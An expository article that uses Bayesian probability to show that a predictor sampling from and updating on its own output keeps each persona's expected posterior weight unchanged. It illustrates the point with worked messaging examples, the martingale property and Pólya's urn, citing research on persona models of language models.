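# What happens to the odds between personas when a Bayesian predictor conditions on its own output

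## What does it mean for a predictor to condition on its own samples?

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, with the probabilities adding up to 1. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or an emoji. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and they write by repeatedly drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities.

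A text predictor often has too little evidence to identify the author. The first lines of an unsigned letter, for example, may fit several authors, and a good forecast of the next line has to allow for each of them. Self-conditioning means sampling from one's own predictions and then updating on the sample as if one had observed it. In the letter example, the predictor generates the next line itself and then treats that line as evidence about the author. For an ideal reasoner, probability theory can determine what this does to the odds between the candidate authors. Experiments are needed to determine how closely real language models follow that ideal.

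### The loop

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the procedure, known as autoregressive sampling. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The program draws one token at random from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model for the next prediction. A text produced this way is called a run, or trajectory. A run may start with or without a prompt, but no outside text is added after that.

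Each token is drawn at random, so the same beginning can lead to very different runs. The network's parameters, the numbers set by training, stay fixed throughout a run. Any change in its predictions between the tenth token and the thousandth therefore comes from the added text.

### Personas as parts of a mixture

Call any system that gives a probability to every possible next piece of text a predictor, and suppose it considers several candidate sources for the text, numbered k = 1, 2 and so on. Each candidate is a persona. For the purposes of calculation a persona is nothing more than its writing habits:

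pₖ(x | h) = the probability that persona k writes x next, after the history h.

The piece x can be a token, a sentence or a whole message, since the algebra is the same for any length. If two personas give the same probabilities to every continuation, no text can be evidence for one over the other, even if their biographies differ.

Before the run begins, the predictor gives persona k a prior weight wₖ, and the prior weights add up to 1. (If the run starts from a prompt, the prior weights already take the prompt into account.) Once there is some text h, the weight becomes a posterior, wₖ(h). The predictor's own forecast, its predictive distribution, averages the personas by their current weights:

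P(x | h) = Σₖ wₖ(h) · pₖ(x | h).

When a piece x arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new weights:

wₖ(h, x) = wₖ(h) · pₖ(x | h) / P(x | h).

So a persona gains weight when it gave the new piece a higher probability than the average did, and loses weight when it gave a lower one. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that the mixture in the first formula is an adaptive predictor whose weights change with the text, though it is easily misread as a fixed blend of sources. After enough text, its forecasts come to match those of the true source.

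Take two personas that send messages. The steady one writes a polite message 90% of the time and a rude one 10% of the time. The surly one writes a polite message 40% of the time and a rude one 60% of the time. Neither persona's messages depend on earlier ones. The predictor starts with a weight of 0.7 on the steady persona and 0.3 on the surly one.

| | Prior weight | Polite | Rude |
|---|---|---|---|
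| Steady persona | 0.7 | 90% | 10% |
| Surly persona | 0.3 | 40% | 60% |
| Predictive distribution at the start | | 75% | 25% |

The bottom row gives the weighted averages, which are 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75 for a polite message and 0.25 for a rude one.

How to divide a body of text into personas is partly a matter of choice. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) write a language model's distribution as a weighted sum over the sources of its training text, some toxic and some polite. They then group the sources into two components, one better behaved than the other. Each group can itself be treated as a single source whose behavior shifts as the text goes on, so such a mixture is easy to write down. Evidence is needed to show that its components resemble characters, or that a trained network updates their weights as Bayes'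 rule requires.

### Why researchers describe language models this way

The current statement of the idea is *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of the AI company Anthropic. In their account, a language model first learns to simulate people and characters by predicting the enormous collection of documents in which they appear. Their example is a short story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants. A model can hardly continue the story well without keeping track of what each of them believes and wants, and the same is true of an argument on a forum. Marks and colleagues call these simulated characters personas and credit them with goals, beliefs and personality traits. The mixture formula needs only the probability that each persona would write a given text.

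A second phase, post-training, refines one character called the Assistant, and chatbot users mostly deal with that character. But developers can get a rough assistant without post-training. In 2021, Askell and colleagues put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request and let the model continue. The sample conversations left the parameters unchanged but conditioned the model, in the probabilist's sense, so that helpful replies became the likely continuation.

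Marks and colleagues don't claim that any of this is original, and the idea has a history. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) proposed that a model shown a few worked examples in a prompt often picks up the task without further training because it infers a hidden concept behind the examples. The paper showed that this ability arises when the training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random generators with an unobserved internal state.

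From 2022 a more literary version circulated, in which the language model is a simulator and the characters in its text are simulacra. Shanahan and colleagues gave the best-known illustration, a game of twenty questions in which a person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. The chatbot generates answers consistent with its earlier ones, without picking an object at the start, and each answer narrows the set of objects that still fit. If the player gives up, asks for the object, and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits the answers just as well. (This doesn't happen if the chatbot first writes an object down in a hidden scratchpad.) In their account, the model likewise maintains a distribution over characters and refines it as the conversation proceeds. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) repeats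 the point in nearly the same terms.

In *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) call this picture the latent posterior model and cite Marks and colleagues among its sources. They write it as the weighted sum and the Bayesian update given above, and add that the formulas hold exactly only for an idealised network.

The evidence from real chat models is suggestive. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) measured a model's surprise at each token of text generated in three roles, where high surprise means the model gave the token a low probability. When the prompt described the matching role, surprise was low from the first token. With a plain prompt, surprise started much higher, and its running average fell towards the matched level over the next several dozen tokens. The paper interprets this decline as a posterior moving from the Assistant to the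 role, but calls the interpretation speculative. That caution seems right, because an ideal mixture would produce such a curve, but so would a network that merely picks up the style of recent sentences. The curve also doesn't measure the posterior weights on the personas.

The mixture describes a model that only predicts, and there is also evidence that it fits less well after post-training. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which the user flips a coin to choose between a harmless probability exercise and a request for help with poisoning a city's water supply, and had the model continue the user's sentence announcing the result. It wrote the side that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. Across many variants of the test, the same model before post-training gave the two sides roughly equal probability, as a plain predictor of coin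 flips should. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is.

### Why training aims at a mixture

Developers don't build a list of personas into a language model, but the way they score its predictions is a reason to expect something like a posterior over personas. The standard score is log loss, which is −log q for each piece of text that actually came next, where q is the probability the model had given that text. The loss is close to zero when the model confidently predicted the right text, and large when it was confident in something else. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the total loss.

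Now suppose the training texts arise in two steps, as in the setting that Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, study. First a hidden source is drawn from a prior, then the text is drawn from that source. (A transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is "Bayes-filtered" if it has trained on such texts, and experimenters like the arrangement because they can compare the network with an exact posterior.) Write P(x) for the probability of a whole text x under this two-step process and Q(x) for the probability the model gives it. The model's expected log loss exceeds the lowest possible value by

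Σₓ P(x) · log [P(x) / Q(x)].

This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when Q equals P, which is the mixture over sources. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) write in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* that the best predictor that does not know the source is the Bayesian one, whose forecast at each step is the posterior-weighted average of the sources' forecasts.

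Suppose the two messaging personas wrote a training collection, the steady one 70% of the conversations and the surly one 30%, with no names attached. A predictor that ignores earlier messages could learn that 75% of messages are polite and forecast 75% every time. That forecast is exactly right for first messages but wrong for second messages, because rudeness clusters. Two rude messages in a row open 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 11.5% of the conversations, while the constant forecast implies 25% of 25%, or 6.25%. After a rude first message, the second is rude 46% of the time. The constant forecast adds about 0.036 to the log loss per pair of messages (in natural logarithms). Training can remove this extra loss only by letting the first message change the forecast for the second, and the loss is lowest when the change follows Bayes' rule. The network need not contain anything labelled "steady"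 or "surly", because the frequencies in the text already reflect the update. This is what Ortega and colleagues mean when they call such training data filtered by Bayes' rule.

Not knowing which persona produced the text adds little to the predictor's total log loss. The mixture gives any text at least wₖ times the probability that persona k gives it, so its total log loss is at most log(1/wₖ) higher than that of a predictor who was told the persona. For the surly persona, this bound is about 1.2, however long the conversation runs.

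The argument so far describes the predictor that minimises the loss, but a given network may not reach that minimum. Genewein and colleagues list four possible reasons: too little data, a network unable to express the right function, imperfect optimisation, and inputs unlike anything in training. They expect better models to come closer to the Bayesian ideal. A commercial model's training text also comes from an unknown mix of sources, with no published prior to compare against. The ideal is still well defined, and we can calculate with it.

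### One turn, and the question

Suppose the ideal predictor starts writing with a weight of 0.7 on the steady persona. No persona has been chosen in advance, so the predictor samples its first message from the weighted average of the two personas' habits, which gives a 75% chance of a polite message. If the message is polite, the predictor adds it to the text and updates on it as it would on anyone else's writing. The steady persona writes a polite message 90% of the time, which is above the 75% average, so its weight rises to 0.7 × 0.9 / 0.75 = 0.84, and the surly persona's falls to 0.16. The chance that the next message is polite rises to 82%, and the process repeats. If the first message had been rude, the steady persona's weight would have fallen to 0.28 and the chance of a polite second message to 54%.

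The predictor's weights on the personas changed even though it received no outside information. It generated the message while uncertain between personas, and conditioning on that message reduced its uncertainty.

If a predictor writes and rereads message after message, does reading its own output push it, on average, towards one persona? There may be a feedback loop, in which polite text raises the weight of the polite writer and so makes more polite text likely. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* describes a broadly similar tendency in language models, which take on personas consistent with the behaviour already in their context, including behaviour they produced themselves. The loop might favour the steady persona, which has a head start. People who think that chatbots slide into bad characters fear instead that one unlucky rude message could tip the run the other way.

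## Why does the expected posterior stay where it is?

When an ideal predictor reads its own output, each persona's average weight after the next piece of text equals its current weight, and the same is true after any number of pieces. The weights do change in individual runs, often by a lot. A few lines of algebra prove the result, and a second proof explains it better.

### One step

Fix a history h and let the predictor draw the next piece x from its predictive distribution P(x | h). To get persona k's expected next weight, multiply each possible new weight by the probability of the piece that leads to it, and add up:

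Σₓ P(x | h) · wₖ(h, x).

By Bayes' rule the new weight wₖ(h, x) is wₖ(h) · pₖ(x | h) / P(x | h), so the sum becomes

Σₓ P(x | h) · wₖ(h) · pₖ(x | h) / P(x | h).

The two copies of P(x | h) cancel, which leaves

Σₓ wₖ(h) · pₖ(x | h) = wₖ(h) · Σₓ pₖ(x | h) = wₖ(h).

The last step works because persona k's own probabilities for the next piece add up to 1. (Pieces with P(x | h) = 0 would mean dividing by zero. But the predictor never draws them, and every persona that still has weight gives them probability zero too, so we can leave them out.)

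One copy of P(x | h) is the probability that the predictor draws the piece x, and the other is the denominator of Bayes' rule. They cancel because a predictor that conditions on its own output uses the same distribution to sample and to update. The proof doesn't assume that there are only two personas, that a persona's messages are independent of each other, or that any persona resembles a real author.

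In the messaging example, the first message raises the steady persona's probability from 0.70 to 0.84 with probability 0.75, or lowers it to 0.28 with probability 0.25. The expected posterior is 0.75 × 0.84 + 0.25 × 0.28 = 0.63 + 0.07 = 0.70.

So the steady persona's head start doesn't raise its expected posterior. The persona gains 0.14 from a polite message and loses 0.42 from a rude one, but a rude message is a third as likely, so the expected change is zero. The loss is larger because the predictor already expected politeness, which makes a rude message stronger evidence than a polite one.

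In *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky gave that name to the general principle that, before you look at the evidence, the expected value of your posterior must equal your prior. His example of a violation comes from a priest's 1631 account of witch trials. Courts treated an evil life as proof of guilt, but they treated a good life the same way, because witches pretend to be virtuous. No consistent set of probabilities allows this, because if one possible observation raises the probability of guilt, another must lower it. The mathematics is much older than the name, and the LessWrong wiki also lists the principle as the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations. *Martingale Score* (2025) turns it into a test for language models: if a model's prior belief predicts which way its belief will move, the model is not updating as a Bayesian would.

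Probabilists call a quantity with this property a martingale. Sheffield defines it for an asset price in the lecture slides *Martingales and risk neutral probability*: "Given all I know today, expected price tomorrow is the price today." The condition applies at every point in a run, including just after an unlucky rude message. A rude first message takes away most of the steady persona's weight, leaving it at 0.28, but its expected weight at every later point is then also 0.28, so on average it doesn't sink further. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) makes the same observation about a patient's estimated risk after a test result.

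### Any number of steps

Suppose the predictor writes two messages. If the first is polite, the steady persona's weight is 0.84, and the second message moves it to 0.92 (probability 0.82) or to 0.47 (probability 0.18), which average to 0.84. If the first is rude, the weight is 0.28, and the second message moves it to 0.47 (probability 0.54) or to 0.06 (probability 0.46), which average to 0.28. Averaging over the first message then gives 0.75 × 0.84 + 0.25 × 0.28 = 0.70 again.

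The general argument has the same form. Write hₙ for the text after n pieces and E[· | hₙ] for the average over everything that could follow it. Then

E[wₖ(hₙ₊₂) | hₙ] = E[ E[wₖ(hₙ₊₂) | hₙ₊₁] | hₙ ] = E[wₖ(hₙ₊₁) | hₙ] = wₖ(hₙ).

The first equality is the law of iterated expectations, which lets us average in stages. The other two use the one-step result. Repeating the argument extends the result to any number of steps.

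Choosing when to stop doesn't change a persona's expected posterior either, as long as the stopping rule depends only on text already written and the run has a maximum length. Suppose the predictor stops after its first polite message, or after two messages if neither is polite. The persona's final posterior is 0.84 with probability 0.75, 0.47 with probability 0.135 and 0.06 with probability 0.115. Without rounding, the average is 0.70.

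Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, explain why a language model ought to behave this way. They imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to generate the rest. The model's only information about the drug comes from its training and the 50 real patients. The generated patients add none, so they shouldn't change the model's forecast on average. If they do, the model is "creating new knowledge", which Falck and colleagues call an introspective hallucination. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) states this requirement for a model that conditions on its own successive answers, over any number of steps.

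Both papers apply the condition to the model's forecasts, while the proof above applies it to the weights on personas. In the messaging example the condition holds for both, and the expected forecast for the second message is 0.75 × 82% + 0.25 × 54% = 75% polite, the same as for the first. When a persona's habits depend on its position in the text, the condition can hold for the weights but fail for the forecasts. If both personas always open with a greeting and never greet again, the forecast for a greeting falls from 100% to zero after one message, although the weights haven't changed. Falck and colleagues avoid this complication by studying data whose order doesn't matter, such as patients in a trial.

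### Drawing a persona once and keeping it

We could instead draw one persona at random, according to the prior weights, and have it write the whole text with no updating. This procedure gives every possible text the same probability as self-conditioning does, even though self-conditioning never picks a persona.

For a text x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, write pₖ(x₁…xₙ) for the probability that persona k writes all of it, which is the product of its probabilities for each piece given the earlier ones. Drawing a persona once and keeping it produces this text with probability

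M(x₁…xₙ) = Σₖ wₖ · pₖ(x₁…xₙ).

Self-conditioning produces it with probability P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁), by the chain rule. After a history h, Bayes' rule has brought persona k's weight to wₖ · pₖ(h) / M(h). Put this into the predictive distribution:

P(x | h) = Σₖ wₖ · pₖ(h) · pₖ(x | h) / M(h) = M(h, x) / M(h).

Each factor in the chain is therefore a ratio of consecutive values of M. When we multiply the factors, each numerator except the last cancels with the next denominator, leaving M(x₁…xₙ).

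For two messages the probabilities are as follows.

| Messages | Draw a persona once and keep it | Sample, update, repeat | Steady persona's weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, polite | 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.615 | 0.75 × 0.82 = 0.615 | 0.92 |
| Polite, rude | 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.135 | 0.75 × 0.18 = 0.135 | 0.47 |
| Rude, polite | 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.135 | 0.25 × 0.54 = 0.135 | 0.47 |
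| Rude, rude | 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.115 | 0.25 × 0.46 = 0.115 | 0.06 |

If somebody first draws a persona from the prior and then generates text from it, the posterior wₖ(h) is the probability that they drew persona k, given the text h. Averaged over all texts of a given length, this equals the overall probability that they drew persona k, which is the prior weight wₖ. A predictor that conditions on its own output produces the same texts with the same probabilities, and the posterior depends only on the text, so its average posterior is also wₖ. The same argument applies to a run already under way, with the current weights in place of the prior ones.

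The equality is stranger than it may look. One way to sample from the mixture is to draw a persona by its current weight, let it write a single message, forget which persona it was, and draw again for the next message. The speaker may then change many times in a run. Even so, the finished texts have exactly the statistics of texts with one speaker throughout, because the updated weights make the later draws agree with the earlier messages to just the right degree. (Drawing afresh from the *prior* weights each time would not work, because it amounts to the constant 75% forecast, which gets pairs of messages wrong.)

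Drawing an unknown parameter from the prior is equivalent to generating observations one at a time from the predictive distribution and computing the parameter from the resulting infinite data set. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, trace this equivalence to a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. They demonstrated the method with ten measurements from a normal distribution with an unknown mean, which gave an estimate of 1.84, and then repeatedly generated another thousand from the predictive distribution. Each repetition ended at a different estimate, but together the final estimates had very nearly the distribution of the ordinary Bayesian posterior. Aswadi and colleagues use the same idea to find out what a trained transformer has learned. They generate many sequences from an empty prompt and treat the value computed from each one as a draw from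 the transformer's prior.

Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, make the argument for sequence models in general and call it "decidedly classical". Their argument requires the model's probabilities to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering the observations doesn't change them. That assumption would clearly fail for words in a sentence, and they apply it only to larger units such as whole documents. The proof for personas doesn't need exchangeability, because it starts from a given list of personas. Exchangeability matters when someone has only the predictor and wants to show that a hidden parameter exists.

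### How single runs can still move

The result holds for the average across runs. In the example, the weight in each run moves from 0.70 to either 0.84 or 0.28 after the first message.

This movement reduces uncertainty on average. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) measure uncertainty as w(1 − w), which is largest at w = 0.5 and zero when w is 0 or 1. They show that the expected squared change in a Bayesian's belief equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In the example, uncertainty starts at 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. After one message it averages 0.75 × 0.1344 + 0.25 × 0.2016 = 0.1512, a fall of 0.0588. The squared changes average 0.75 × 0.14² + 0.25 × 0.42², which is also 0.0588. The two quantities match because the average of w′, the weight after the update, is w, so both equal the average of w′² minus w².

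Uncertainty can rise in a particular run. For example, a polite message followed by a rude one leaves the steady persona at 0.47 and raises uncertainty to about 0.249. But averaged across runs, the sum of the squared changes can't exceed the initial uncertainty of 0.21, however long the runs are. So a predictor can't keep swinging between personas indefinitely, which is part of why runs eventually settle. Augenblick and Rabin found that real forecasters break this rule. In forecasts of geopolitical events by over three thousand people, there was 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified.

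The average change also depends on the scale. Many people prefer to track log-odds, the logarithm of w / (1 − w), because each piece of evidence then adds or subtracts a number. A polite message adds log(0.9/0.4) = 0.81 to the steady persona's log-odds, and a rude one subtracts log(0.6/0.1) = 1.79. From a weight of 0.70, the average change is 0.75 × 0.81 − 0.25 × 1.79 = +0.16. After a rude first message, with the weight at 0.28, the average change is −0.39. On this scale the leading persona does seem to pull further ahead, and a graph of log-odds could convince someone that the feedback loop is real.

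The graph would show growing certainty. Log-odds stretch the ends of the probability scale, so a step from 0.98 to 0.99 is much larger in log-odds than one from 0.50 to 0.51. Plain odds have a similar problem. The steady persona's odds against the surly one start at 2.33 and average 4.03 after one message, but the surly persona's odds against the steady one also rise, from 0.43 to an average of 0.79. The two personas can't both be gaining on each other, so a rise in average odds doesn't show that either one is. Only the probabilities keep the same average, and they determine how often each persona's kind of text appears.

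### Text from an outside writer

Now suppose the messages come from somebody else who writes like the steady persona. The predictor's weights and update rule are unchanged, but a polite message now arrives 90% of the time instead of 75%. The steady persona's expected weight after one message is 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.28 = 0.784, up from 0.70. If the writer is surly, it is 0.4 × 0.84 + 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.504. Outside text therefore shifts the weights, on average, towards the persona that matches its author. When the predictor conditions on its own output, the expected weight is the average of these two cases, weighted by the personas' starting weights, which is 0.7 × 0.784 + 0.3 × 0.504 = 0.70.

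Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, describe the difference with two characters. Alice doesn't know the true state and expects her posterior to stay the same on average. Carroll knows the true state and expects Alice's posterior for it to rise. Their proof uses the fact that an observation that moves Alice's probability for the true hypothesis from p to q is q/p times as likely for Carroll as for Alice. For example, if the steady persona is the true one, a polite message moves its probability from 0.70 to 0.84. Carroll gives that message a 90% chance, which is 1.2 times Alice's 75%. Observations that favour the truth are therefore always more likely than Alice expects. The statistician I. J. Good, in *List of Properties*, gave the version for log-odds: on average, relevant evidence raises the log-odds of a true hypothesis and lowers those of a false one.

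The philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone would collect evidence if the expected probability of every hypothesis stays where it is. *The principle of predicted improvement* (2019) answers that a Bayesian should still expect to give more probability to whichever hypothesis is true. Suppose someone secretly draws one of two personas, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Before any message, the weight on the drawn persona averages 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. After one message it averages about 0.70, even though the expected weight on each named persona is unchanged.

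With two personas, the false one must lose weight on average because the true one gains. With three or more, a false persona can gain for a while. For example, a third, brisk persona might be polite 80% of the time, with weights of 0.5 for the steady persona, 0.2 for the brisk one and 0.3 for the surly one. If the brisk persona is the true one, the steady persona's expected weight rises from 0.50 to 0.53 after one message, because brisk messages are polite more often than the 73% average and at first resemble the steady persona's. Hart and Rinott (2022), in a later paper also called *Posterior Probabilities*, show that a false hypothesis's expected posterior can fall and rise again many times, even with coin tosses, though it still goes to zero with enough tosses.

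## What does Pólya's urn show, and where does the comparison stop?

Pólya's urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. We draw a ball at random, return it along with another ball of the same colour, and repeat. George Pólya introduced the urn to model, among other things, the spread of infectious disease (Pemantle, 2007, *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*). Each red draw makes red more likely next time, much as a polite message makes the next message more likely to be polite. The urn is simple enough that we can calculate exactly where this feedback leads. It is also a Bayesian predictor conditioning on its own output, though it is easy to map onto personas incorrectly.

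### Where the share of red goes

If the urn holds R red balls out of N, the next draw is red with probability R/N. The expected share of red after that draw is

(R/N) · (R + 1)/(N + 1) + (1 − R/N) · R/(N + 1) = R/N.

The share of red is a martingale. If the urn holds 7 red balls and 3 blue, a red draw raises the share from 0.70 to 0.727 and a blue draw lowers it to 0.636. A red draw is more likely but moves the share less, so the expected share after the draw is still 0.70.

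The order of the draws doesn't affect a sequence's probability. From one red ball and one blue, the probability of drawing red, red, blue is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and the probability of blue, red, red is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. The denominators are 2, 3 and 4 in both cases because the urn gains one ball per draw. The numerators are 1 and 2 for the two reds and 1 for the blue, wherever they fall. Any particular sequence of n draws with k reds has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!.

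There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the total probability of k reds is 1/(n + 1), whatever k is. After 100 draws, for example, the urn is equally likely to have gained 0, 50 or 100 red balls. A general theorem about martingales guarantees that the share of red balls in each run approaches a limit. As the draws continue, the possible shares fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly, so the limit is uniformly distributed and is as likely to lie between 0.1 and 0.2 as between 0.5 and 0.6.

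*Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025), an undergraduate text, remarks that this is surprising at first, since positive feedback, which might be expected to make one colour take over, seems inconsistent with a uniform distribution. About 10²⁹ different sequences of 100 draws contain 50 reds and only one contains 100, which is why ordinary coin tosses tend to split about evenly. In the urn, the feedback exactly offsets this difference in number by making the single all-red sequence as probable as all the evenly split ones put together.

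### The urn as a Bayesian

A coin can take the place of the urn. It comes up red with an unknown probability θ, called its bias, and blue otherwise. A convenient prior for θ is the Beta(a, b) distribution, whose density is proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹. Its mean is a/(a + b), and Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution. When the coin comes up red, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by θ, which turns Beta(a, b) into Beta(a + 1, b). When it comes up blue, the rule multiplies the density by 1 − θ, which gives Beta(a, b + 1).

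The Bayesian's forecast for the next toss is the mean of the current distribution, *a*/(*a* + *b*). This is also the share of red in an urn with *a* red balls and *b* blue ones. Updating on a toss changes the forecast exactly as adding a ball changes the share. So a Bayesian who starts from Beta(1, 1), samples a colour from their own forecast and updates on it is running Pólya's urn. *Computable de Finetti measures* (2009) calls this sequence the Beta-Bernoulli process and gives the urn as its step-by-step description.

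The balls in the urn at the start represent the prior, an interpretation used in *A nonparametric urn-based approach to interacting failing systems* (2010), which models loan defaults with urns. An urn with 7 red balls and 3 blue corresponds to Beta(7, 3), which is also what a Bayesian with a uniform prior believes after seeing 6 reds and 2 blues.

Draws from Pólya's urn have the same probabilities as tosses of a coin whose bias was chosen at random, once, before the first toss. By a theorem of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, the same is true of any exchangeable sequence of reds and blues that can continue forever. A sequence is exchangeable if the probability of any finite stretch depends on how many reds and blues it contains but not on their order. For Pólya's urn, the bias of the imaginary coin is the limiting share of red.

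The condition that the sequence can continue forever is necessary. If an urn holds one red ball and one blue ball and you draw both without returning them, red-blue and blue-red are equally likely, so the pair of draws is exchangeable. But no random choice of coin can produce this pair, because any coin flipped twice sometimes gives the same colour both times.

When an exchangeable predictor conditions on its own output, the result is equivalent to choosing a source once and keeping it, even if nobody has supplied a list of personas.

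### A composition, not a colour

If the two colours in Pólya's urn stand for two personas, the urn settles on a mix of them rather than on one. For example, if the share of red approaches 0.6, four draws in ten will continue to be blue forever.

A colour corresponds to a piece of text, such as a polite message, and a composition corresponds to a persona, because a persona is a set of probabilities for what comes next. If red stands for polite, the steady persona is a composition of 90% red and the surly persona is 40% red. The share of red in the urn is the predictor's forecast of politeness, not its weight on any persona. In the messaging example, that forecast starts at 75% and moves toward either 90% or 40%, depending on which persona the run settles on. It never approaches 100%, because neither persona is always polite.

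The urn that starts with one ball of each colour corresponds to a predictor with one persona for every possible rate of politeness from 0 to 100%, all equally plausible at the start. No single persona ever gets a posterior near 1. Instead, the posterior concentrates in a narrowing band around one rate, and after 1,000 draws its standard deviation is at most 1.6 percentage points.

Confusing colours with personas also leads to wrong probabilities. In an urn that starts with 7 red balls and 3 blue, the expected share of red stays at 0.70, but red ends up in the majority in about 91% of runs, not 70%. Pemantle gives the limiting share of red for an urn that starts with a red and b blue balls as Beta(a, b), so here it is Beta(7, 3), with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of about 0.14. This is also the distribution of the seventh smallest of nine numbers chosen uniformly between 0 and 1.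 That number exceeds one half when at most six of the nine fall below one half, which has the same probability as getting at most six heads in nine fair coin tosses, 466/512 or about 91%.

The martingale property fixes the average final share of red at 0.7, but many different distributions have that average. We can read 0.7 as the probability that red wins only if every run ends at exactly 0 or 1, because the average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. A persona's posterior ends at 0 or 1 when the personas can be told apart, but the share of red in this urn doesn't.

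### Adding more balls per draw

We can strengthen the feedback, and push the urn towards that all-or-nothing ending, by returning each ball with s more of the same colour instead of one. The share of red is still a martingale, by the same calculation. Only the proportions matter, so adding 100 balls at a time to an urn of 7 red and 3 blue is like adding one ball at a time to an urn with 0.07 of a red ball and 0.03 of a blue one. *Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023) notes that the mathematics also works with fractional balls. The limiting share of red therefore has a Beta(7/s, 3/s) distribution.

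| Balls added per draw | Limiting share of red | Runs with red in the majority | Runs ending above 99% red | Runs ending below 1% red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(7, 3) | 91% | under 0.01% | almost none |
| 10 | Beta(0.7, 0.3) | 73% | 22% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Beta(0.07, 0.03) | 70% | 61% | 22% |
| 1,000 | Beta(0.007, 0.003) | 70% | 69% | 29% |

The mean is 0.7 in every row, while the variance, 0.21 × s/(s + 10), grows with s from 0.019 towards 0.21. This limit is the largest variance possible for a quantity between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.7, and it is reached only if the quantity is always 0 or 1. So for large s, nearly every run ends almost entirely in one colour, which is red with probability 0.7.

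With s = 1,000, the first draw almost determines the rest of the run. The first ball is red with probability 0.7, and after a red draw 1,007 of the 1,010 balls are red.

The same thing happens with any number of colours. Statisticians call the general version the Dirichlet process. According to *The Dirichlet Process with Large Concentration Parameter* (2011), Sethuraman and Tiwari showed in 1982 that as the total weight of the prior shrinks to zero, the random composition converges to a single outcome, chosen at random in the prior's proportions. In *A Conversation with Jayaram Sethuraman* (2008), Sethuraman objects to the way statisticians had treated the total weight as a sample size, with zero meaning no prior information. He argues that the result is a very informative prior. For the urn, it means that the composition is certain to be one pure colour and only which colour is uncertain.

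A predictor choosing between a few personas is in much the same position, since it is certain that one of them is the source but unsure which. So the urn with large s is the one that matches lock-in, and here the colours can stand for personas. The urn matches where runs end and how often they end there, but not how they get there. If each persona wrote only in its own colour, the first message would identify it. Real writing habits overlap, and in the messaging example one polite message raised the steady persona's weight only from 0.70 to 0.84. No choice of starting balls and s reproduces that example exactly, because its prior has two spikes, at 90% and 40% polite, and no Beta distribution has that shape.

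Strong feedback alone doesn't make an urn's final share random. Suppose that after each draw we add 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one ball of the other colour. Pemantle reports a theorem that the share of red then goes to one half in every run, and remarks that many people find this counterintuitive. When the share of red is x, red makes up on average (1 + 999x)/1,001 of the added balls, which is always slightly closer to one half than x is. The share is therefore no longer a martingale. The pull towards one half is so weak that multiplying the number of draws by ten closes only about half a percent of the remaining gap, but it never stops. Drawing the leading colour more often than its share warrants would instead bias the urn towards a single colour. Given enough time, a tiny but steady departure from the martingale can determine where every run ends.

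### Why early draws matter most

In the original urn, one draw changes each color's share a lot when there are few balls and hardly at all when there are many. The first n draws account for n/(n + T) of the variance in the final share, where T is the number of balls at the start. If the urn starts with one red and one blue ball, the first draw accounts for a third of the variance and the first ten for 83%. *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* compares this to the way early decisions set the course of a life.

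The more balls an urn holds, the less each draw changes the mix. With 7 red balls and 3 blue, the first draw accounts for 9% of the variance and the first ten for half. *Functional limit theorems for Pólya urns with growing initial compositions* (2022) gives the same explanation for why early draws lose their influence when the initial number of balls is very large. *Analytical computation of frequency distributions of path-dependent processes* (2015) observes that we can treat an urn that has been running for a while as a new Pólya urn with more balls and weaker reinforcement. If we add s balls at a time, T/s replaces T in the formula, and with s = 1,000 the first draw accounts for 99% of the variance.

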